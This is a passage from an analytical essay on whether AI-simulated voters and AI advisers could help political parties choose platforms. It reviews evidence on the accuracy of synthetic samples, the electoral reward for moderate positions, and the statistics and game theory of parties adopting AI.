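*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses the same simulated ratings to calculate a margin of error. The method measures how far simulated averages missed the real ones in an earlier survey and widens the range for new questions accordingly. These ranges contained the true average 97% of the time, but they were typically about 30 points wide on a 100-point scale. Party staff could probably guess voters' average rating of a group to within a range that wide, such as 45 to 75, without using the method.

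Those simulations used older models, but tests from 2026 found similar errors. Some of these tests used digital twins, which are simulated voters that each represent a particular person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. The rent-freeze table shows the same error, which would arise if the model gave every renter the typical renter's answer. Disagreement among renters would then vanish, and the gap between renters and homeowners would grow.

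The survey company Prolific questioned 996 Americans and tried to reproduce their answers with simulated people. It gave the model no personal information at first, then demographic facts, then transcripts of interviews with the participants. Its researchers still concluded that simulation suits exploratory work and cannot replace measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study, which found that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they stand for.

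Simulated voters do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party Americans would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models did not help. An earlier test, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, found that upgrading to GPT-5 did not reliably improve accuracy either, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions submitted by other researchers to 2,000 real adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulated sample failed to reproduce the human answers on either political or non-political subjects.

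Verasight, which published all three reports, sells surveys of real people, and Prolific recruits respondents, so both companies benefit if simulated voters seem inaccurate. Pew, a non-profit, reached much the same conclusion. The pattern makes simulated voters less useful to a party, because Trump's approval is already reported in the news and the party would most like help with policies that nobody has polled.

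Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents, but distinguishes measuring opinion from forecasting elections, which a simulation might be able to do. An election forecaster doesn't need to talk to anyone, and the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. In 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms, simulated surveys missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily.) With only 14 races, the gap could easily be chance. But simulated voters would have to beat the polls, not just match them, to give a party an advantage in forecasting results.

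### Reactions to messages

AI models are better at predicting how people's answers change when they read something. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as the participants would under each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. It was about as high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, so the model was not just recalling results.

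GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of many people. Pooled forecasts can be accurate even though practitioners barely beat chance, because pooling cancels out many individual mistakes. The 70 experiments also covered very different subjects, and it is probably easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one across such a range than to rank eight leaflets about the same policy. The version of the study later published in *Nature* supports this. It added 15 "megastudies", which each compare many treatments in one large experiment, and GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A party without AI might therefore get similar help by averaging the guesses of a few dozen people, though that would take longer. According to the economist Steve Bickley, combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either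 alone.

Bickley notes that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This does little harm if a party only wants to know which leaflet is best, but it matters more when the party is weighing votes against something else. Suppose Riverside's leaders will accept losing at most half a point of vote share. If the model doubled the size of every effect, a policy that would really lose them 0.4 points would appear to lose them 0.8, and they would reject it. Staff could halve every forecast, but only if they knew that the exaggeration was the same for policies as for messages.

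Other researchers have tried the approach on different kinds of experiment:

| Type of experiment | Number | What the AI model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 154 | 76% of main effects, 47% of interactions |
| Field experiments from economics | 276 | 78% of outcomes |

The psychology figures come from work by Cui and colleagues, which *The AI interviewer* summarises. A main effect is the effect of a treatment on everyone, while an interaction is a difference in that effect between groups, such as renters and homeowners. GPT-4's poor results on interactions suggest that simulated voters are more useful for finding one message for the whole electorate than for matching messages to groups. This weakness matters less because such matching has brought little benefit in most experiments with AI-written messages.

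Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, which is closer to an election. The 78% comes from *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), which reports that predictions were much less reliable for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Many political arguments are about these subjects. The model may also have been trained on some of the well-known economics papers that the experiments came from. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that, in the study of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's forecasts correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments.

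Accuracy will probably improve as developers train models for this purpose. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. A firm that has tested hundreds of advertisements could train a model on its own archive, but a small party could not. If that worked well, whoever had the most test results would have the advantage, even if every party could buy the same underlying model.

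### Proposals that a voter has not judged

To choose a platform, a party has to predict how voters will react to policies, and an experiment from Brazil comes closer to testing this than the tests on messages do. During the 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people among 67 proposals. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the participants, along with facts such as their age, education and political views, then had the models predict the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts.

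The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were usually more accurate than a simple rule that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't predict a preference. This result is more useful to a party, which already knows that its supporters prefer its programme to its rival's but may not know which parts of it they like. All the models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a degree.

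A model could also make a small survey more informative. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, were a poor guide to which proposals were popular in the whole group, with an R² of roughly 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding a model's predictions for other participants raised the R² to about 75%. This might help a local party that can interview only a handful of voters.

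However, the models predicted a new person's choices after seeing other people's choices among the same 67 proposals. The test does not show whether they could predict reactions to a proposal that nobody had judged, which Riverside would need if it invented a new kind of rent control. The participants were also volunteers. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

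### After opponents attack a policy

A poll taken before a campaign shows what voters think of a policy before opponents have attacked it. Opponents can then reduce support by arguing that the policy won't work. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments on people, finds that evidence of a policy's failure lowers support by about as much as evidence of its success raises it. The review could not estimate how large these effects are in ordinary life, where people hear competing messages from many sources.

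Riverside could add an attack to the instructions and ask its simulated voters again. Models handle this kind of message test fairly well. It is harder to predict which attack Harbour will choose, how much it will spend, whether newspapers will take up the attack and how well Riverside will answer. An error in any of these predictions could matter more than an error in the simulated voters' reactions.

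Voters also discuss policies with each other and judge them partly by who proposes them. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated people in both situations, although the subject was foreign policy. It repeated three experiments in which people had decided alone, discussed a decision as equals in a chatroom, or advised a leader. One experiment tested whether people think less of an offer if it comes from an adversary, as they tend to, by giving participants the same proposal with different accounts of who had written it. GPT-4o's simulated people matched the human result in all three experiments when they decided alone, and moved in the right direction in five of six comparisons between groups. Guessing would get at least five of six right about one time in nine. GPT-4o may also have learned the original results in training,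 since they were public in 2022.

None of these tests measures how well AI predicts support for a policy that has been under attack for months. A good test would have a model use only information from before a campaign to forecast how much support real proposals would have at the end of it, then compare the forecasts with later polls or referendum results. Parties could start by running this test on any campaign that took place after the model's training data ended.

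### After a policy takes effect

A model that predicts what voters will think of a policy once they have lived with it has to predict what the policy will do, whether voters will notice, and whether they will credit or blame the party responsible. In Riverside's forecasts, the rent freeze wins votes but reduces the number of homes, while planning reform does the opposite. If voters eventually judged the party by rents and the supply of homes, the policy that was more popular at the first election could be less popular by the third. Simulating voters' reactions to only a description of each policy would not predict this reversal.

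Forecasts of how opinion will change over several years are slow to test, and by the time researchers had the results, the model they tested would be obsolete. They could instead give a current model the details of old policies, but its training data probably includes how those turned out. A leader who wants to know how planning reform will look in ten years may learn more from housing economists than from simulated voters, though the economists can't say whom the public will credit for it.

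### Judgment without quick answers

Choosing a platform also involves deciding which forecasts to trust and what else to find out. The experiments above provide little evidence of how well AI makes these decisions, because researchers chose the questions and the model only had to answer them.

A model that drafted a platform might stop at its first idea, or rate its own draft above a better one by the party's staff. A cautious party would therefore not let the same model judge its own draft.

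A party can check a model's judgment about messages fairly quickly, because a campaign can survey people this week and try a better leaflet next week. It can check a model's judgment about a platform only at an election every few years, and the result also depends on the economy and the popularity of the leaders. Riverside might therefore get more from a model that designs experiments on real voters than from one that imitates voters. For example, a model could write the attacks Harbour is likely to make on planning reform, and Riverside could then survey real people to see how many still support the policy after reading them.

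## How many votes a change of policy position wins

Suppose an AI model could predict exactly how voters would react to every housing policy the Riverside Party might adopt. The party would gain the difference between the votes its best available policy would win and the votes its leaders' own choice would have won. Even perfect predictions would gain it few votes if voters hardly react to positions. Real voters often don't know where the parties stand, and many support the same party for life, whereas in Downs's theory all voters react to positions.

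Researchers measure the reaction in either vote share or margin, where a vote taken from the rival counts twice.

### Moderate and extreme candidates

Most of the evidence comes from the US House of Representatives, where candidates from the same party take different positions in the same year. *Out of Step, Out of Office* (Canes-Wrone, Brady and Cogan, 2002) studied elections from 1956 to 1996. After adjusting for district ideology, challenger quality and campaign spending, it found that members who voted with their party more often in Congress won a lower share of the vote. Moving from the middle of the party to its extreme lowered a member's vote share by 1 to 3 points, or their margin by 2 to 6 points. When Wilkins extended the analysis in 2012, the effect in the most recent decade was close to zero.

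Districts that choose extreme candidates may differ from other districts in ways that such adjustments miss. To address this, Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, compared districts where an extremist narrowly beat a moderate in the primary with districts where the moderate narrowly won. Luck probably decided these close primaries, so the two groups of districts should be similar on average, and any gap between the party's general election results in the two groups should be due to the nominee. Hall estimated candidates' ideology from who donated to them. Between 1980 and 2010, nominating the extremist lowered the party's vote share by about 9 to 13 percentage points (18 to 26 points of margin) and its chance of winning the seat by at least 35 percentage points.

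Those figures now look much too high. Hall and Daniel Thompson had used the same design on elections from 2006 to 2014, and the political scientist Adam Bonica alerted them to a problem. Hall and Thompson (2025) explain in *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* that the party was already weaker in the districts that narrowly nominated extremists. Its last presidential candidate had received 6 to 12 points less of the vote there than in districts that narrowly rejected them. Only 113 of the primaries were decided by less than 10 points, too few for chance differences between districts to average out. Once Hall and Thompson adjusted for the presidential vote, most of the effect disappeared, and they withdrew the finding. For 1980 to 2012, the same adjustment leaves a penalty of 4 to 5 points of vote share, or 8 to 10 points of margin. They warn that the design can't show whether the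 penalty has shrunk since. The design also compares two different politicians, who differ more than one politician does before and after adopting a new policy.

### Wins above replacement

Analysts of recent elections argue mostly about "wins above replacement" (WAR), a baseball term for how much better a player is than an ordinary substitute. The website Split Ticket predicts the margin in each race from the district's partisanship and demographics, incumbency and campaign money, and subtracts the prediction from the result. Split Ticket's *Full Wins Above Replacement (WAR) Database* (2026) gives the example of a Democrat who was predicted to win by 1 point but won by 4, for a score of 3.

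Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) compares how House incumbents from different caucuses (groups of like-minded members) did relative to expectations. In 2018 the Blue Dogs, the most conservative Democrats, did 4.8 points better than expected and 5 points better than the Progressive Caucus. Moderate Republicans did almost 4 points better than the hardline Freedom Caucus. The order within each party was the same in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

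However, Split Ticket found basically no link between moderation and success among Democrats when it used the standard academic score, which is based on members' votes in Congress. It distrusts that score, which rates the left-winger Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more moderate than Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. It also acknowledges that its comparison does not show cause and effect. Looking only at incumbents probably makes moderates look stronger than they are, because a weak Blue Dog in a Republican-leaning district tends to lose and drop out of the data, while a weak progressive in a safe seat stays in.

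*The New York Times* published an analysis that found an advantage for moderates. Bonica replied in *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion* that the advantage disappears after adjusting for fundraising and incumbency. Lakshya Jain, a co-founder of Split Ticket, then repeated the analysis in The Argument using WAR scores, which already adjust for both. He compared candidates backed by moderate fundraising groups with those backed by progressive or far-right ones, and the moderates still did better. Adjusting for fundraising may understate the reward for moderation. Donors tend to give less to a party that nominates an extremist, so some of the difference in fundraising results from the candidates' positions.

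Bonica and Jake Grumbach then disputed the scores themselves, accusing Split Ticket of making undisclosed adjustments that favour moderates. According to *Moderation is good for its own sake*, Jain answered that the adjustments are tiny and don't affect the main result. Even an undisputed score would be a noisy measure of one politician. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates* (2025) that a baseball player's yearly score rests on more than 100 games, while a politician faces at most one general election every two years. The score also depends on the opponent. Yglesias (2026), in *Twenty-three points on the midterms and the narrative*, notes that Angela Alsobrooks looks like a terrible candidate in the 2024 scores because she ran against Larry Hogan, an unusually popular Republican.

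### A smaller reward in 2026

The best recent test avoids some of these problems. Caley and Wertheimer (2026), in *2026 Election Recap I*, trained language models to judge from candidates' websites and advertisements which caucus each candidate sounded most like. They compared candidates of the same party on the same ballot in the same precinct, so the same voters were judging both. From 2020 to 2024, a typical moderate's margin was 4 or 5 points better than that of a typical candidate from the party's flank. In 2026 the gap shrank by almost half, to between 2 and 3 points.

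On election day, Caley and Wertheimer, who would rather moderates had no advantage, published 51 predictions about which of two candidates would do better. Of the 46 they could check by mid-November, 35 were right. If the races were independent, random guessing would get at least that many right less than one time in a thousand. This is good evidence that moderate-sounding candidates do better, but those candidates may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

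Matt Bruenig looked at the same election in *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, and concluded that the moderates' advantage was minuscule at best. His main objection is that analysts often add the same national swing to every district to estimate what an average Democrat would have won. If the party gains 10 points in a district where it had 20% of the vote, it has won over one in eight of the people who did not vote for it before. Winning over one in eight in a district where it had 80% would add only 2.5 points. Adding 10 points there too would put the expected result at 90%, so a Democrat who won 85% would seem to have fallen 5 points short rather than beaten expectations by 2.5. Progressives often represent very safe districts, so adding a uniform swing makes them look worse. Caley and Wertheimer's comparison does not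 use swings from an earlier election, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Nobody has established why the gap narrowed. *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated In the Midterms* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that both progressives and centrists reined in some of their positions before the vote. The reward for moderation may also be declining over the longer run, since fewer Americans now split their votes between parties, as Kuriwaki documents. When voters choose a party rather than a person, a candidate's own positions matter less, and the party's positions could matter more. Comparisons between candidates of the same party can't measure the effect of the party's positions.

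### Whether voters notice a new manifesto

In Europe the whole party usually moves, and voters may not notice. In *Is Anybody Listening?* (2011), Adams, Ezrow and Somer-Topcu combined election surveys from several European countries with measures of how far parties' manifestos had shifted to the left or right. When a party's manifesto shifted, voters did not systematically change their view of where the party stood, and they did not change their party loyalties either. They did respond to where they believed the parties stood. Positions therefore seem to matter to voters, but a manifesto is a poor way to tell them that a party's position has changed.

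Later studies have been more encouraging. Fernandez-Vazquez found in 2014 that manifestos shift voters' perceptions, but only slightly. The same year, Adams and his colleagues reported that voters' perceptions of where parties stand on European integration follow the judgments of political experts rather than the parties' manifestos. The experts consider everything a party says and does. Seeberg, Slothuus and Stubager found that Danish voters updated their views quite accurately when parties changed position on particular issues. Left-right averages may hide this, because a party can make one well-known change while the rest of its manifesto stays the same.

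American voters also overlook most individual positions. LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* found little relationship between how House members voted on most issues and whether people who disagreed with them voted to re-elect them. The exception was Barack Obama's health-care law, whose opponents were about 10 percentage points less likely to support a member who had voted for it. An adviser that could identify the few positions voters will notice would be more useful than one that ranked every position by popularity.

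### What a party loses by moving

A party that changes position also has to explain why. In survey experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling described hypothetical candidates to Americans and varied whether each had always held a position or recently switched to it. People thought less of candidates who had switched, even when they agreed with the new position, partly because switching seemed dishonest. Voters may also doubt that the change will last. Lee, Moretti and Butler argue in *Credibility and Policy Convergence* (2002) that a politician who cannot commit to a moderate policy has no reason to follow it once elected, so voters have no reason to believe the promise. The penalty seems to depend on the subject. Tavits (2007) found that parties tended to gain votes by shifting on economic policy and lose them by shifting on matters of principle. Riverside could probably change its position on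 rents more safely than on abortion.

Breaking a pledge in office does a party more harm. Britain's Liberal Democrats promised in 2010 to vote against any rise in university tuition fees, then joined a coalition that nearly tripled the maximum fee. Their vote share fell from 23% to 8% at the next election, although governing with the Conservatives would have lost them votes anyway.

The party's own supporters may object too. Daniller, Cerda and Hartig (2026), in *Should congressional candidates seek common ground or push hard for party priorities?*, found that voters in both American parties were fairly evenly split on that question, so a move to the centre will disappoint many of them. Few will defect to the other party, but activists can stop canvassing.

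In a proportional system, supporters who dislike a party's new position can also start a rival party. After Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats cut unemployment benefits in Germany, left-wing dissidents formed a new party and allied with the former communists. The alliance won 8.7% in 2005, more than twice what the former communists had won alone in 2002, and the Social Democrats finished one point behind the Christian Democrats. Karreth, Polk and Allen (2013) found that social democratic parties in Germany, Sweden and Britain won votes at first by moving to the centre but lost them at later elections. An AI model told to maximise votes at the next election would not take those later losses into account.

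### *Deciding to Win*

American Democrats have already tried choosing positions by mass testing. *Deciding to Win* (Bazelon, Harper Pope and Kerr, 2025) draws on surveys of more than 500,000 people. Welcome, a group that supports moderate Democrats, published the report. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm led by David Shor that also tests campaign messages, collected the data but did not endorse the conclusions. A party might ask an AI adviser to rank positions and recommend running on the ones at the top, and the report is probably the closest public example of such advice.

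Bazelon and colleagues polled 190 policies, 105 of them Democratic and 85 Republican. Letting the government negotiate more drug prices was more popular than 98% of the Democratic policies, while admitting more refugees was near the bottom. They also asked voters how much the Democratic Party should prioritise each issue and how much it seemed to prioritise it, then looked for the largest gaps between the two. They advise the party to talk more about the cost of living and less about climate change and democracy, to drop unpopular economic proposals such as forgiving student loans, and to move towards the centre on immigration, crime and energy. The most popular policies among swing voters were also popular among people who had not voted, so they see no conflict between persuading swing voters and turning out non-voters.

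Critics attacked the report's data and reasoning. The Nation (2025) objected that readers have to trust the polling method and the Split Ticket scores that the report uses to show that moderates win. ZNetwork complained that Bazelon and colleagues assume voters distrust Democrats on certain issues because the party moved left on them. According to Semafor's *Left-wing ideas have wrecked Democrats' brand, new report warns*, the strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio criticizes "polling-ism", the practice of treating opinions as fixed when a party could change them by describing an issue differently. Her argument would be stronger if chatbots could persuade people.

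Bazelon and colleagues define moderation as taking popular positions, even anti-establishment ones, but much of their evidence that moderates win comes from comparing caucuses. Members of the Blue Dog caucus could do well for reasons unrelated to how their policies poll.

Bazelon and colleagues acknowledge that, judging by ballot measure results, ordinary issue polls exaggerate support for liberal policies, and they used a different method to correct for this. But even in an accurate issue poll, the gain in support from changing a policy is much larger than the gain in votes. Suppose Riverside replaces a policy that 45% of voters support with one that 60% support, a gain of 15 points in the poll. If a third of voters hear about the change, and it decides the vote of one in ten of those it pleases, the party gains half a point of vote share, or one point of margin.

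The advice may also come too late to use. Kamala Harris tried to moderate during her short 2024 campaign, but most voters still thought her too liberal. Bazelon and colleagues attribute this to her earlier positions and her refusal to break with Joe Biden on any major issue. They conclude that a party can't govern one way and campaign another, which means it would have to follow the advice for years.

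### What a feasible move is worth

A rough estimate can start from the gap between moderate and flank candidates in Caley and Wertheimer's data. It also needs two guesses. The first is how much of that distance a party crosses between elections, which is rarely all of it. The second is how much of the gain it keeps after some voters disbelieve the change and some supporters leave.

| | Low | Middle | High |
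|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between flank and moderate (points of margin) | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Share of that distance the party moves | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the gain it keeps | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Gain in margin (points) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A feasible change of position is therefore worth about 0 to 2 percentage points of margin. This assumes that the race has two parties, that the party starts near the extreme of its own side, that it changes position early enough for voters to hear of it, and that the gap is due to positions rather than to the kind of people who hold them. A party that abandons one famous and hated policy could gain more, and so might a national party that changes its whole image. A party that breaks a pledge or provokes a split could lose far more than 2 points.

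An AI adviser adds only the part of this gain that the party's own staff would have missed. In Riverside's forecasts, the rent freeze beats planning reform by 1.6 points of vote share, or 3.2 points of margin if every vote comes from the party's only rival. If a model forecasts a gain that large from a single policy, the leaders should ask how many voters it assumes will notice the policy.

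## How strong the pressure on parties to adopt AI is

Extra votes help a party only if they change who wins a seat or how many seats it gets. Another half a point could decide a tied race but would make almost no difference to a candidate who is 15 points ahead. The pressure on parties to adopt AI therefore depends on both how many votes AI wins them and how close their races are.

### From votes to victories

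A party can't know an election result in advance, but it can usually say what margin it expects and how far off that might be. If results scatter around the expected margin in a bell curve (a normal distribution), a small gain raises the chance of winning by roughly:

increase in chance of winning ≈ φ(μ/σ) × δ/σ

- μ is the margin the party expects without AI, in percentage points. It is negative if the party expects to lose.
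- σ is the uncertainty about that margin. About two-thirds of results fall within σ points of μ.
- δ is the gain in margin from AI.
- φ is the height of the standard bell curve. It is 0.40 at the centre, which represents a tied race, and only 0.004 three standard deviations away.

In a tied race with an uncertainty of 5 points, a gain of half a point raises the chance of winning by about 0.40 × 0.5/5 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. This formula is an approximation that works best for small gains, so the table gives exact figures.

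| Expected margin without AI | Chance of winning without AI | With a gain of 0.5 points | With a gain of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54% | 73% |
| −5 | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| −10 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| +15 (a safe seat) | 99.87% | 99.90% | 99.98% |

These figures assume two candidates, a rival without AI, an uncertainty of 5 points in the margin, and a tool that shifts the expected margin without changing how predictable the result is. Polling averages missed the margin in 14 Senate races in 2026 by 6.4 points. With that much uncertainty, a half-point shift would raise the chance of winning a tied race by 3 percentage points instead of 4.

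AI could plausibly add half a point to a party's margin, though nobody has shown that it does. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend won 15,197 more net votes by testing its advertisements. Among 2.5 million voters, that is 0.6 points of margin, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 55%. But the campaign could run those tests without AI. A feasible change of policy position might add perhaps 0 to 2 points, and only part of that would be due to an AI adviser. A gain of 3 points would take something like Riverside's switch from planning reform to a rent freeze, and its staff could work out without AI that a rent freeze is popular.

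The advantage amounts to few seats across a whole legislature. The Cook Political Report rated 36 House races as toss-ups before the 2022 midterms. Raising a party's chance of winning each of them by 4 percentage points would gain it one or two seats on average, which could occasionally decide who controls the House.

Under proportional representation, seats follow vote shares, so there are fewer contests that a few votes can decide. A party that gains half a point of margin by taking votes from a single rival adds a quarter of a point to its vote share, which is worth less than half a seat in a parliament of 150. That gain matters more to a small party near the minimum share for entering parliament. If the threshold is 5% and the party expects exactly that, give or take a point, an extra quarter of a point raises its chance of getting in from 50% to 60%. Such parties may have the strongest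 reason to adopt AI, although they have the least money to spend on it.

### What election results can teach a party

Even if AI did win half a point, parties could hardly learn this from election results. Imagine that researchers could choose at random which campaigns use AI, then compare how far the two groups' margins exceeded expectations. The number of races they would need in each group is:

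n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With the same uncertainty of 5 points, detecting a gain of half a point takes about 1,570 races per group, while detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 44. The House has 435 seats, so filling the two groups in the larger experiment would take every district in more than seven elections, or over 14 years. Counting only wins and losses would raise the half-point requirement to about 2,500 races per group, because a narrow defeat would count the same as a heavy one.

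In practice, nobody assigns AI to campaigns at random. In a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026), 61% of respondents at firms with more than 25 employees had enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. If the large firms' clients won more often, it might be because they had more money.

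A campaign can learn about its ads much faster by randomly assigning them to individual voters instead of whole electoral races, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with 2 million voters in a single election. It can't test a platform that way.

Parties could still copy winners without knowing why they won. Suppose that elections pair parties at random, that a party with AI beats one without it 54% of the time, and that every loser copies the winner's method. If x is the share of parties that use AI, the replicator equation then becomes:

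x′ = x + 0.08 × x × (1 − x)

The 0.08 is the difference between winning 54% of these contests and winning 46%. Starting from 10%, the share of parties using AI would take about 28 elections to reach half, which is 56 years for the House. With a 3-point advantage, it would take six elections.

This calculation overestimates how fast AI would spread, since losing parties often copy the wrong thing or nothing at all. If AI's advantage is around half a point, elections alone would spread it so slowly that the technology would be replaced many times before most parties adopted it.

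### When both sides adopt

All of these figures are for races in which only one side has AI. The next table shows a tied race in which Riverside and its rival, Harbour, can each adopt AI. Each cell gives Riverside's score and then Harbour's. A party's score is its percentage chance of winning, minus 1 if it adopts AI. The 1 is an invented figure that stands for money, staff time and dependence on a supplier.

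| | Harbour does without AI | Harbour adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Riverside does without AI** | 50, 50 | 46, 53 |
| **Riverside adopts AI** | 53, 46 | 49, 49 |

Whatever Harbour does, Riverside scores 3 points more by adopting AI, and Harbour faces the same choice. So both adopt, and both score 49 instead of 50, because their gains in votes cancel out but each still bears the cost of AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever the cost is between 0 and 4 points. Above 4 points, neither party would want AI.

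The gains might not cancel completely. Message testing wins more votes for a campaign that can afford more airtime, so a rich party could keep some of its advantage even after a poor one adopts the same tools. A party that adopts early may also be ahead for one election, as the Democrats were in 2012 before the Republicans copied their main tools.

Dependence on the AI provider could be the main drawback of adopting AI. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company disabled them for every customer. A campaign that had replaced its analysts with one of those models would have needed a substitute immediately, and might not have found one in time if this had happened in the last week before an election.

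When both parties adopt AI, policy can also change without changing who wins. If Riverside and Harbour both propose a rent freeze based on their models' output, voters will get one whichever party they elect, and no major party will back planning reform.

### Adopting before the evidence

A party can have a reason to adopt AI without proof that it works. In the payoff table, adopting AI takes away 1 point whether or not it works and adds 4 if it does, so it is worth adopting if the party thinks the chance that it works is more than one in four. Election results can't show whether it works, so leaders can hold that belief for decades without anything to contradict it.

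Campaign managers also have their own careers to think about. A manager who loses will have to explain refusing a tool that the other side used, but probably won't have to explain using it. Adopting AI in case the other side does is therefore attractive even to a manager who privately doubts that it wins votes, and a rumour about the other side's tools may be enough to prompt it.

Another explanation for rapid adoption is that AI saves staff time. In a May 2026 survey covered by Campaigns & Elections, 77% of campaign professionals said they used AI to increase production. A press officer who can use a language model to draft a statement in five minutes instead of an hour will keep using it whether or not it changes any votes.

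Campaigns can run cheap survey experiments on AI-written advertisements, but these don't measure the effect on election results. A campaign would need about 4,400 respondents per version to detect a 3-percentage-point advantage for an AI-written advertisement over a human-written one, assuming a yes-or-no question about voting for the candidate and no statistical adjustments. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues use, the test would cost about $22,000. If the AI-written advertisement wins, the campaign has good reason to use AI for advertisements, but the advantage would be far smaller on television than in the survey, and the test doesn't measure how well AI chooses policies.

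Most campaigns keep such results private. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns may withhold failures to avoid embarrassment and successes to avoid helping the opposition. A rival that hears of the experiments but not their results has to guess whether AI is working, and it is safer to assume that it is.

### How consultants carry a method between campaigns

American campaigns buy much of their strategy from consulting firms that work for several candidates at once. The consultant Tommy Hopper admitted in 2010 to reusing a message from a Kansas congressional race for clients in Tennessee and Alabama. *Connecting the Candidates* (Nyhan and Montgomery 2014) tested whether sharing consultants generally makes campaigns more alike.

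They searched federal spending records for payments that House candidates made to strategy, media and polling firms in the 2002, 2004 and 2006 elections. They linked two candidates if both had paid the same firm at least $25,000. For strategy, they used other researchers' coding of candidates' websites shortly before each election. One score measured how much a candidate stressed issues on which voters trust their party more. Another measured how many risks the candidate took, such as attacking the opponent. Their equation was:

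y = Xβ + ρWy + ε

- y is a candidate's score for strategy.
- Xβ is the effect of the candidate's circumstances, such as party, region, incumbency and how friendly the district is.
- Wy is the average score of the candidates who share consultants with this one, giving more weight to those who share more firms.
- ρ measures how closely the candidate's strategy follows that average.
- ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

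Nyhan and Montgomery estimated that if everyone who shared a candidate's consultants stressed their party's issues one standard deviation more, the candidate would stress them about a third of a standard deviation more (ρ = 0.346). The estimate for risk-taking was smaller (ρ = 0.105). The pattern for issue emphasis was about as strong among incumbents as among challengers.

To check whether similar candidates simply hire the same firms, Nyhan and Montgomery randomly swapped consultants among candidates of the same type, or in similar districts or regions. The real links fitted the data better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. However, Nyhan and Montgomery could not rule out that candidates choose a firm because they already like its strategy, or that parties steer them to it.

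If consultants do influence their clients this much, one firm could spread AI advice to many campaigns. A firm that used a model to rank issues might change what a dozen candidates stress, even though none of them had decided to rely on AI and some might not know the firm was using it.

The method would spread mainly within one party. Nyhan and Montgomery counted the firms active in each of the three elections, 488 in all, and only one worked for both parties in the same election. The other party would have to imitate the method, hear about it secondhand, or get it from a software company that sells to both parties.

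Nyhan and Montgomery argue that the market disciplines consultants, because firms with winning records attract more clients. But a winning record is a poor measure of a small advantage. If AI raised the chance of winning a tied race from 50% to 54%, a firm that used it in 20 such races would win 10.8 on average, compared with 10 for a firm without it. Luck alone often changes such a total by two or more. Candidates could therefore hire a firm that had only been lucky and adopt whatever software it used.

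Campaign funding adds to the pressure to adopt AI. Party committees guide candidates to firms they trust, then help pay for the campaign. Donors may also push for AI, since asking which tools a campaign uses is much easier than judging its strategy. In the AAPC survey, 56% of consultants said that clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the past year, and another 31% expected such questions to start.

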